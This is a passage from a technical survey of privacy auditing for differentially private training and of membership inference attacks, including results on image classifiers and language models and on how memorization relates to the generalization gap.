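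They combined this with an auditor who sees every update. The canary was a gradient of length $C$ with a single nonzero entry. At each update, the auditor prepared one noisy gradient sum with the canary and one without it, and computed the inner product of each with the canary. After rescaling, the inner products are normally distributed, centred at 1 with the canary and at 0 without it. Each update supplies two observations, so two training runs replace thousands. The results below are for a Wide ResNet, a common image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. It reached 79% accuracy at $\varepsilon=8$.

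| Proven $\varepsilon$ | Audit using the Gaussian shape | Audit using the general inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 3.73 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 7.09 | 5.07 |

The proven bound for an observer who sees every update is therefore nearly exact, even on an ordinary dataset. The audit measures single updates and relies on theory to combine them, so it would probably miss a mistake in how the software selects its batches.

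The audit did catch other bugs, which Nasr and colleagues planted in software with a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 1.27. When the code clipped the average gradient instead of each record's gradient, the audit showed that $\varepsilon$ was above 35. It also detected a bug that added slightly too little noise, which made the true value 1.57. The older methods missed even a true value of 2.17.

### Audits that see only the finished model

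Audits find much less evidence when they use only the finished model's loss on the canary. With the same classifier and $\varepsilon=8$, Nasr and colleagues could show only that $\varepsilon$ was at least about 1.6. On images of random pixels, they could not show any lower bound above zero.

Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, got much closer by choosing the model's initial parameters. The privacy guarantee holds for any starting point, so an auditor can pick the most revealing one. They first trained without privacy on other images of the same kind, so that ordinary training images had small gradients from the start of private training. This made the canary, a blank image, stand out. The table shows their estimates for a proven $\varepsilon$ of 10.

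| Dataset | Random starting parameters | Chosen starting parameters | Chosen parameters, 1,000 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.41 | 6.48 | 7.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 4.96 | 6.95 |

The first two columns of results are for training sets of 30,000 and 25,000 images. On MNIST, five rounds of preliminary training halved the average length of the clipped gradients and nearly doubled the estimate. The set-up is plausible because developers commonly start from a model trained on public data, although an attacker would have to influence which model they start from.

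Annamalai and De Cristofaro chose the test's threshold on the same models they used to measure its errors, a common shortcut that can make the estimates slightly too high. They also used the full dataset for every update, which is the case in which the finished model can lose the least evidence, as the linear example showed. With random batches, seeing the trajectory gives an additional advantage.

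### Estimating what the last update hides

Steinke and colleagues asked how much leakage to expect from the finished model when training uses random batches. They pretended that every loss is linear, which makes an exact calculation possible. The finished model is then a sum of gradients and noise, and only the direction of the canary's gradient matters. If each update includes the canary with probability $q$, the observer has to distinguish two distributions:

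$$\text{absent: }\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2T),\qquad \text{present: }\text{Binomial}(T,q)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2T)$$

The binomial term counts how many updates included the canary. With $q=0.01$, $T=10{,}000$ and $\sigma=1$, it is about 100, and the accumulated noise also has a standard deviation of 100, so the strength is about 1. An observer who sees every update can give more weight to those that seem to contain the canary, which raises the strength to about $q\sqrt{T(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1)}$ for long runs with a small $q$, or 1.3 here. At a 1% false positive rate, the true positive rate is about 9% for the finished model and 15% for the trajectory. The difference disappears when the noise in each update is so strong that no single update stands out, or when every update uses all the data.

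Steinke and colleagues compared this linear estimate with the standard proof and with audits of the finished model. They trained 1,024 CIFAR-10 models for each audit and fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2 on a dataset of conversations.

| Model | Batch size | Proven $\varepsilon$, all updates | Linear estimate, finished model | Audit, finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4096 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
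| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 1024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Smaller batches greatly weaken the privacy guarantee against an observer who sees every update, but they barely change the linear estimate or the audit results. The accuracy of the image classifiers also hardly changed. Developers often choose very large batches because they give better proven values of $\varepsilon$, but these results suggest that batch size has little effect on what someone with only the finished model can learn about the training samples.

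The audits still found only about a third of what the linear estimate allows. To check whether the estimate is attainable, Steinke and colleagues ran training 100,000 times with a canary gradient and 100,000 times without it, with all other gradients set to zero. The audit then nearly matched the estimate, except in very short runs. The same canary gradient was much harder to detect in the finished model when the other gradients came from real training images. Inserting a mislabelled image and measuring its loss worked better there, although canary gradients usually work better when the auditor sees every update.

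The linear estimate isn't a guarantee, and Steinke and colleagues built training procedures whose finished models reveal more than it predicts. One uses an artificial penalty term that, at every update, shifts the content of each parameter to the next and multiplies it by a large number. The newest gradient goes into the first parameter. Old gradients end up in separate parameters, enlarged so much that later noise hardly affects them, and the finished model contains a readable record of the whole run. Another procedure achieves the same with a malicious dataset and no penalty. Steinke and colleagues consider both too contrived to occur in practice. Because such examples exist, proving that the finished model reveals less than the trajectory requires assumptions about the loss or the data.

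### Audits from a single training run

Training a thousand models is feasible for small classifiers but not for large language models. In 2023, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski showed how to audit a model with a single training run. The auditor prepares many canaries, tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data, and trains once. The auditor then guesses the outcomes and may abstain on doubtful ones. If training satisfies differential privacy with $\delta=0$, the auditor is no more likely to reach any given number of correct guesses than if each guess were independently right with probability $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$, which is about 73% for $\varepsilon=1$. A higher success rate is evidence that $\varepsilon$ is larger.

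The number of guesses limits what such an audit can show. If all of an auditor's 100 guesses are right, the result at 95% confidence is $\varepsilon\ge3.5$. A later version by Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues puts one canary from each pair into the training data, and the auditor guesses which one. This is the candidate-pair game from the theory of the generalization gap, and it gave tighter bounds for auditors who see the updates.

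In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) improved the canaries by computing how changes to their pixels would affect the auditor's success after a complete training run, then adjusting the pixels to increase it. In some settings, this more than doubled the lower bounds on $\varepsilon$ obtained from the finished model's outputs. They optimized the canaries on a small network trained without differential privacy, and the canaries still worked on larger networks trained with DP-SGD.

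In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that when auditors see every update, turning each canary's signal into a yes-or-no guess loses information. They instead add up the signals over the run and get tighter limits from one run, using the fact that the normalized sum is approximately normal. Most work in this field went into converting guesses to $\varepsilon$, as *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) recounts, while the signal usually remained the model's loss or the inner product of an update with the canary's gradient.

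### Comparing two versions of a model

Developers often release a model, train it further on new data and release it again. In the background section's running-average example, two consecutive averages were enough to calculate the mean of the newest batch. Michel and colleagues showed that, similarly, the versions just before and just after the model is trained on the target can contain all the evidence about the target in the sequence of releases.

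The argument starts from the likelihood of the whole sequence, which splits into one factor per transition between versions, as it did for Langevin updates. Transitions before the target arrives have the same probability under both hypotheses. So do transitions after it has arrived, because the observer knows the version from which each one starts and the new data don't contain the target. These factors cancel in the likelihood ratio, leaving only the factor for the transition that used the target.

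Suppose the running average covers ten batches of ten normally distributed numbers, and the target lies five standard deviations from their mean. In its own batch, the target has a strength of $5/\sqrt{10}\approx1.6$, and a test with a 1% false positive rate detects it about 22% of the time. In the final average, the target is one of 100 numbers, so its strength falls to $5/\sqrt{100}=0.5$ and the same test detects it 3% of the time.

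The cancellation works only if the target affects a single transition and each transition depends only on the version before it. It fails if the target stays in the data for later versions, if the observer lacks the version just before the target arrived, or if the optimizer uses past gradients, as momentum does.

Michel and colleagues then audited a simple clothing-image classifier trained on Fashion-MNIST with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon=8$. They split 2,500 updates into five phases with separate data and released a model after each. Their canary was the image with the most atypical gradient among 1,000 real images. They put it into the last phase in half of the runs and ran the test 1,900 times. The area under the curve (AUC) in the table is the probability that the test gives a higher score to a random run with the canary than to one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

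| What the test uses | AUC | Lower limit on $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters before and after the phase | 0.623 | 0.49 |
| Parameters of all versions, phase unknown | 0.608 | 0.41 |
| Difference between the losses before and after the phase | 0.534 | 0.10 |
| Losses from the finished model only | 0.509 | 0.00 |

The canary was in the last phase, so no later training had diluted its signal in the finished model. The sequential tests in this table therefore do better because they can compare the finished model with the previous version. The best result is still only a sixteenth of the proven $\varepsilon$. The canary was a real image rather than a worst-case gradient, and the auditor saw the model only at the start and end of each phase and had to treat the 500 updates in between as one. In a separate experiment with ten visible updates, the same kind of test was almost perfect without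 added noise, but its AUC fell to 0.60 at $\varepsilon=1$.

### Do the parameters reveal more than the losses?

In Michel and colleagues' audits, the parameters gave much better results than the losses of the same two versions. For a finished model, however, a theorem by Alexandre Sablayrolles and colleagues from 2019 implies that the losses are enough. It assumes that training produces parameters $w$ with probability proportional to

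$$\exp\left(-\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i}\ell(w,z_i)\right)$$

where the sum runs over the training points. Including a point $z$ multiplies this expression by $e^{-\beta\ell(w,z)/n}$ and changes the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The log-likelihood ratio is therefore a constant minus $\beta\ell(w,z)/n$. The constant depends on the data but not on $w$, so the only thing the test needs from the model is its loss at $z$.

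Langevin training approaches this distribution if it runs for a long time with shrinking steps. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, point out that ordinary training doesn't. It uses steps of substantial size, stops after a limited time, and gets its randomness from the batches. They derived the distribution of the parameters for ordinary training that has settled near a minimum, assuming that the loss is roughly quadratic there and that removing one point changes neither its curvature nor its lowest value. Without momentum or a penalty on large parameters, the resulting score for a point $z$ is

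$$\ell(w,z)-\frac1\eta\left(\frac1n\|H^{-1}g\|^2+2\,(H^{-1}\bar g)^\top(H^{-1}g)\right)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient at $z$, $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the other training points, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The vector $H^{-1}g$ estimates the direction and relative size of the shift that $z$ causes in the minimum. The score depends on the size of this shift and whether it aligns with $\bar g$, and neither can be computed from the losses alone.

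Suri and colleagues tested the score on small networks and compared it with a simple loss threshold and with LiRA, a strong attack that compares a model's loss with the losses of many other models. The table gives true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate.

| Dataset | Loss threshold | LiRA | Parameter-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 (shopping records) | 1.0% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
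| MNIST, odd or even digits | 1.0% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.1% |

The parameter-based score also uses the gradients of all the other training points, which LiRA doesn't need. To separate this advantage from access to the parameters, Suri and colleagues gave the same knowledge to attacks that see only losses, by training comparison models on all the data except the target. On a smaller version of Purchase-100, the parameter-based score had an AUC of 0.79 and the better of these attacks 0.74. But LiRA reached 0.77 using less information about the data, so these attacks were not close to the best possible, and the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the parameters. When Suri and colleagues withheld the other training points from their own attack, it became much weaker, which suggests that an outsider who downloads a model gains far less from its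 parameters than a developer who audits it.

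## Memorization, the gap and attack success in trained models

Researchers often say that a model has memorized a training point if a test can identify it. They use "memorized" in at least three senses, and a model can memorize a point in one sense but not another.

### What memorization means

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined it through a point's own label. A learner memorizes the label of a training example if the model predicts that label after training on the example, but probably wouldn't after training on all the others. For an example with features $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the score is

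$$\mathrm{mem}_i=\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr[h_{-i}(x_i)=y_i]$$

where $h$ is the model trained on all the data, $h_{-i}$ is the model trained without example $i$, and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. If a photo of a cat has the label "truck", a large network that trains on it will nearly always answer "truck", and one that doesn't will almost never do so. The score is then close to 1.

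This score is also the advantage of a crude membership test that flags the example whenever the model predicts its label. Anyone who can query the model can therefore detect a point whose label it has memorized. Averaged over the training set, the score almost exactly equals the generalization gap in the 0–1 loss, because $h_{-i}$ was not trained on example $i$.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, instead counted the bits of training data that a model's parameters store. Some of what a model learns is general, such as the rules of arithmetic, and they don't count that as memorization. To remove it, they compare the model with a reference model trained on far more data. The number of bits memorized about a text $x$ is

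$$\max\left(0,\ \log_2\frac{p(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

where $p(x)$ and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ are the probabilities that the two models give the text. This is how many bits the trained model saves someone who wants to compress the text and already has the reference model.

To measure how much a model can memorize, Morris and colleagues trained small language models on random tokens, where there is nothing general to learn. A sequence of 64 tokens from their vocabulary of 2048 contains 704 bits. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter, however large the dataset was. A model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, enough for 36,000 complete sequences or about 6 bits from each of four million. This limit depends on the setting. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses a similar method with random labels and finds about 0.785 bits per parameter.

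In the remaining sense, which the earlier sections used, a model has memorized a point if a test can detect that the point was in the training data.

These senses of memorization can differ widely, even for an ordinary photo of a cat. Suppose every model labels the photo correctly, whether or not it trained on it, so the label memorization score is 0. Models that trained on the photo give the correct label a probability of 99.9%, and the others give it 90%. On the log-odds scale these are 6.9 and 2.2. If the log-odds vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 1, the best test of whether a model trained on the photo is wrong only about 1% of the time. Yet training on the photo lowers the log loss on its label by just 0.15 bits.

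If the same phone number appears in eight training documents, removing one of them barely changes the model. By a leave-one-out definition, the model has therefore memorized none of the documents, and no test can determine whether a particular one was in the data. The parameters may still store all ten digits, which is about 33 bits.

### Why accuracy can require memorization

Feldman argued that accurate models need label memorization when the data have a long tail, meaning that many kinds of example are so rare that a dataset contains only one or two of each. Label memorization looks like a defect because the rest of the data give no reason to expect the label.

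Suppose there are 1000 training images with ten possible labels, and 20% of all images belong to 200 rare kinds, each making up 0.1% of all images. Images of one kind share a label, which reveals nothing about the labels of other kinds. About 74 of the rare kinds appear exactly once in the training data. A learner that memorizes the labels of those 74 images also correctly labels fresh images of the same kinds, which make up 7.4% of all fresh images. A learner that ignores them has to guess their labels, so its error on fresh images is 6.6 percentage points higher.

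If the same 20% were spread over 20,000 kinds, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, about 198 training images would be the only one of their kind, but memorizing them would lower the error by only 0.2 points. A single image doesn't show which of the two tails it came from, so the safe choice is to memorize images from both. Feldman's theorem has the same form. Not fitting examples that are the only one of their kind raises the error by at least the number of them that the model gets wrong, times the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared once.

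In this example, ignoring the single images leaves the generalization gap at 6.6 points, because the error rises by 6.6 points on both the training images and fresh ones. The exposed images are now those that appear in pairs, because removing one of a pair makes the learner ignore the other.

Differential privacy directly limits the memorization score. At $\varepsilon=1$ no test can have an advantage above 0.46, so no label can have a score above that. The 74 single images require a score of 0.9, so a private learner must lose accuracy on rare kinds of images.

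Memorization doesn't always help a model generalize. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorization, a useful rare example and a mislabelled one can't be told apart by how much each influences the model's prediction on itself, only by whether it improves predictions on other examples. Another survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), notes that memorizing can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets. But *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can also help a model with new inputs that combine their features.

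### How the average gap hides individual points

A generalization gap of 1 percentage point with 10,000 training examples could mean that every example has a memorization score of 0.01, or that 100 examples have a score of 1 and the rest have 0. The second case would fully expose those 100 people's membership in the training set.

In linear regression, one can calculate which points are exposed. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, fixed one data point and drew the other training points at random from a Gaussian distribution with $D$ features. The fixed point's gap is its expected loss when the model has not trained on it, minus its expected loss when the model has. It depends on two properties of the point:

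- The leverage $h$ measures how unusual the features are, as a squared distance from the mean in units of natural variation. It is the same quantity as the atypicality $K$ in the batch test, with features in place of gradients, and its average is $D$.
- The residual $r$ is the difference between the point's true response and the response that the best possible linear model would predict.

Training on the point pulls the model's prediction towards its response and shrinks the prediction error by a factor of about $(n-D)/(n-D+h)$. For squared loss, the expected gap is then approximately

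$$\text{gap}\approx\frac{2\,r^2h}{n-D}$$

A point is therefore most exposed if its features are unusual and its response is hard to predict. The gap is small for an unusual point that fits the general pattern and for a typical point with a moderate residual.

The same model also gives the strength of the best test that sees only the loss at the point. Training on the point moves the prediction by about $|r|h/(n-D)$. The other training points move it randomly with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{h/(n-D)}$, where $\sigma$ is the noise in the responses. The ratio is

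$$s\approx\frac{|r|}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{h}{n-D}}$$

provided that the residual is large compared with those random movements. The table uses $n=1010$, $D=10$ and $\sigma=1$.

| Leverage $h$ | Residual $r$ | Expected gap | Best advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.23 |

The average gap over the population is 0.02, the same as the gap for the typical point in the top row. The point in the bottom row has a gap 36 times as large, but it barely affects the average.

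Neural networks have no such exact formula, but the last layer of most of them is linear. Dorseuil and colleagues treated that layer as a regression on the network's internal features and computed a version of the score for each training point from a single trained model. They checked whether the score identified the points most vulnerable to a strong attack that used 200 additional models. For a small CIFAR-10 network, the 5% of points with the highest scores included 63% of the 1% most vulnerable points. Ranking by training loss found 54%, and random choice would find 5%. The score beat the loss in seven of eight settings, though in several of them it still missed most of the vulnerable points.

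A developer can't simply delete the exposed points, because, as Dorseuil and colleagues note, deleting them often exposes others.

### Comparing the model with shadow models

The attack in that comparison was LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. The ideal test would compare how likely the finished parameters are with and without the target point in the training data, but nobody can compute those probabilities for a neural network. LiRA replaces the parameters with a single number, the model's loss on the target, and estimates how it varies:

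1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random subsets of similar data, so that some train on the target and others don't.
2. For each group of shadow models, the attacker fits a normal distribution to their results on the target, after converting the probability of the correct label to log-odds.
3. The attacker queries the real model on the target and calculates how much more likely its result is under one distribution than under the other.

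Suppose models that trained on a certain photo give its correct label log-odds of 6 on average, and models that didn't train on it average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the real model gives 5.5, that result is about 400 times more likely if the photo was in the training data. Another photo is so easy that both groups average 8. The real model has a lower loss on this photo, but that isn't evidence that the model trained on it. An attack that uses one loss threshold for all photos would flag the easy photo first.

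Carlini and colleagues showed that an attack using a single loss threshold can fail badly at identifying members. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy and a generalization gap of 8 points, the attack was right 60% of the time overall. All of the 1% of images with the highest loss were non-members, but only 48% of the 1% with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be members, were training images. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members. At low false positive rates, LiRA found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

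They argued that researchers should judge attacks by the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate. Attacks with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in how reliable their flags are, as with the two tests of equal advantage in the background section.

Low false positive rates also matter because members are usually rare. Suppose one person in a hundred is in the training data. A test that flags half of the members and 10% of everyone else produces about 20 false alarms for each member it finds. A test that flags 10% of the members and 0.1% of everyone else produces about one false alarm for each member it finds.

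### How closely attack success follows the gap

*Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban, 2026) ran LiRA on more than 1000 image classifiers with the same architecture, each trained on a similar set of 30,000 CIFAR images. The models differed mainly in how they were trained, for instance in whether training used data augmentation, which randomly alters an image every time it is used. The share of members that the attack found at a false positive rate of 0.1% rose clearly with the gap between training and test accuracy. Test accuracy alone was a much worse predictor. The share differed up to a hundredfold between models with the same test accuracy, and up to tenfold between models with the same gap.

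The table shows some of the models they describe individually. "Mirror" flips images left to right, "cutout" blanks out part of the image, and "crop" shifts the frame.

| Augmentation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | Members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76.6% | 23.5 | 19.56% |
| Mirror | 98.8% | 72.6% | 26.2 | 4.52% |
| Cutout | 99.2% | 76.5% | 22.7 | 9.95% |
| Cutout and mirror | 98.9% | 81.4% | 17.5 | 4.61% |
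| Crop | 95.8% | 84.3% | 11.5 | 0.73% |
| All techniques | 94.9% | 89.2% | 5.8 | 0.18% |

Combining all the techniques reduced the share of members found from 19.56% to 0.18%, close to the 0.1% that guessing would give. It also made the model much more accurate.

The mirror model doesn't fit the overall trend. It had a larger gap than the model without augmentation, but the attack found less than a quarter as many of its members. The larger gap came entirely from worse accuracy on fresh images. The model fitted its training images slightly less well, which makes individual images harder to identify. Attack success was also almost the same for the mirror model and the cutout-and-mirror model, although their gaps differed by nearly nine points.

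This is consistent with the proof that the generalization gap equals the advantage of the attack that flags every image the model labels correctly. For the mirror model, that advantage is 0.262. But the attack flags 99% of training images and 73% of fresh ones, so a single flag is again weak evidence that an image was in the training set.

Checkpoints from a single training run show a similar mismatch between the gap and attack success. As training accuracy rose from 97.4% to 100%, the gap fell from 24.2 to 23.2 points, but the share of members the attack found rose from 8.3% to 18.3%. At an earlier checkpoint with a gap of 17.7 points, the attack found only 0.16% of members. Across the ten augmentation settings that Rahmani and colleagues list, attack success correlates about as strongly with training accuracy (rank correlation 0.90) as with the gap (0.89).

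The 0.18% result is for one attack, and a better attack might find more members. When a model was trained with one complex augmentation technique, an attacker who trained the shadow models the same way was up to five times as successful. For the model trained with all the techniques, training the shadow models the same way made the attack worse. An optimal attacker can't do worse with more information, so this suggests the attack was far from optimal on that model. Carlini and colleagues also used augmentation, and their attack found 8.4% of members at the same false positive rate, according to Rahmani and colleagues.

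In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026), the accuracy of most attacks also rises with the generalization gap. But some points remain at risk even in models that generalize well. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) found that these points were often outliers within their class, as the regression formula would suggest. They also tested label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less certain labels. On shopping records, it raised test accuracy from 87.5% to 88.5%. The gap hardly changed, going from 10.2 to 10.6 points, but the attacker's advantage rose from 0.14 to 0.16.

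*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) compared several predictors of LiRA's success across ten architectures and four image datasets. The accuracy gap explained 68% of the variation in the share of members found at a 0.1% false positive rate. The share of fresh images with a higher loss than 99.9% of the training images explained 94% of that variation.

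This statistic works better because it counts the points whose losses training changed most. Some images outside the training set have a very high loss because they are unusual or hard. The training set contains similar images, but their losses are low because the model has learned them. LiRA can identify these training images because models that weren't trained on them do badly on them. An average over all points dilutes this signal with the many images that the model would have labelled correctly without training on them.

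### Language models after one pass over the data

Language models usually see most of their training text only once, and their average loss on it is almost the same as on fresh text. Some attacks still appeared to work well because of how researchers had chosen the test data. In one common benchmark, the members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members are articles from after 2022. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier using only the words in each article, not the model, identified 94.7% of members with 5% false positives.

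They avoided this problem by using a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. Text used in training before the checkpoint counts as members, and text used after it as non-members. Because the developers had shuffled the data, both groups come from the same distribution. Wang and colleagues tested six published attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, near the end of their first pass over the data. The attacks had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

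None of these attacks uses reference models, which show how hard a text is for a model that hasn't seen it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4000 of them to run LiRA on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. For models trained for one pass on about 20 tokens per parameter, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, and model size had no consistent effect. So there is evidence of membership, but it is weak, and finding it took 128 reference models per attack.

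Repeating the training data made the attack considerably more successful. Against a model with 44 million parameters, the attack's AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it, although the model processed the same number of tokens in both cases. Against a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

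Even the most confident guesses were often wrong. In a pool where half of the texts were members, 713 of the 1000 with the highest scores were members. Hayes and colleagues then tried to extract those members by prompting the model with the first 50 tokens of each and asking for the next 50. For the easiest one, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of success. Morris and colleagues found models where a membership test scored 0.97 out of 1, but no training text could be extracted. The conference version of the Hayes paper, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, adds that many decisions on individual texts depend so much on the randomness of training that they are no better than a coin flip.

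Morris and colleagues fitted a formula for how well a loss threshold identifies training samples, based on the ratio of model capacity to dataset size. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a ninefold increase in data reduced the attack's measured score from 96% to 55%, where guessing scores 50%. The formula predicts that the attack fails completely at 100 or more training tokens per parameter, a ratio most modern models reach.

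This prediction covers only attacks that use the model's loss alone. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) found clear membership evidence in OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters that had trained on 4 trillion tokens. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its original training and inserted new documents. For each of 7814 pairs of similar documents, a coin toss decided which one to insert, as in the candidate-pair game from the theory. They compared the result with the developer's own run of the same stage, which used the same data in the same order without the inserted documents.

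Among 4832 pairs of previously unseen documents, a single insertion raised a document's log-likelihood by an average of 0.0221 nats per token more than its partner's, or about a 2% increase in the probability of each token. Measured against the twin, the inserted document had the larger increase in 85.4% of pairs. An observer who knows both candidates and has the twin could therefore identify the inserted one with an advantage of 0.71, even though the average effect on the loss is small.

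Deciding whether a single document was in the training data is much harder without its partner. The table shows how the result depends on the attacker's comparison model. The last column gives the number of pairs needed to detect, with 80% probability and a 5% false positive rate, that a whole collection was in the training data.

| Comparison model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
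| None, loss only | 0.519 | not reported |
| Published checkpoint from before the last stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Same recipe and data, different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Twin | 0.767 | 13 |

Even with the twin, the attack found only 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate when it used one threshold for all documents. If 0.2% of the candidates were members, more than 99 of every 100 flagged documents would be false alarms. A near-zero gap therefore protects a typical long document against someone who has only the finished model, and gives it considerable protection even against someone with a good reference.

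Short, formulaic texts were easier to identify. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type of document, the attack found 52% of StackExchange posts but 5.5% of arXiv papers. To set each threshold, an attacker would need documents of that type known not to be in the training data.

An attacker without comparable non-members could also mistake the effect of similar documents for membership. Papers from arXiv that Banaei and colleagues never inserted gained 0.0421 nats per token because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. This is nearly twice the effect of inserting a paper.

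A small generalization gap does little to hide that a model trained on a whole collection, because evidence from each document adds up. An author testing whether a company trained on their whole body of work therefore needs far less evidence per document than someone testing a single page. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) had already combined evidence from paragraphs to test whole documents and datasets. Banaei and colleagues' figure of 13 pairs depends on each document having a closely matched partner that was not in the training data, which may be hard for an outside author to obtain.

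Repetition also makes documents easier to identify. For arXiv papers, the effect on the log-likelihood grew in proportion to the number of copies. At a 1% false positive rate with separate thresholds, the attack found 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. Each repeated setting had only about 100 pairs, so these rates are rough.

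How much an observer can detect also depends on when they see the model. Banaei and colleagues compared 24 checkpoints of their run with matching checkpoints of the twin. Documents inserted in the first 4000 of about 24,000 updates had an average effect of 0.084 nats per token at the next checkpoint, but only about 21% of that remained at the end of training. Documents inserted after update 20,000 started at 0.022 and kept 82%, because the learning rate had fallen and less training followed. The two groups were about equally detectable in the finished model, but an observer with intermediate checkpoints could have found much stronger evidence about the early documents.

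Banaei and colleagues trained both models further to turn them into chat assistants, using the developer's full procedure with the same data in the same order. Afterward, 89% of the average effect remained.
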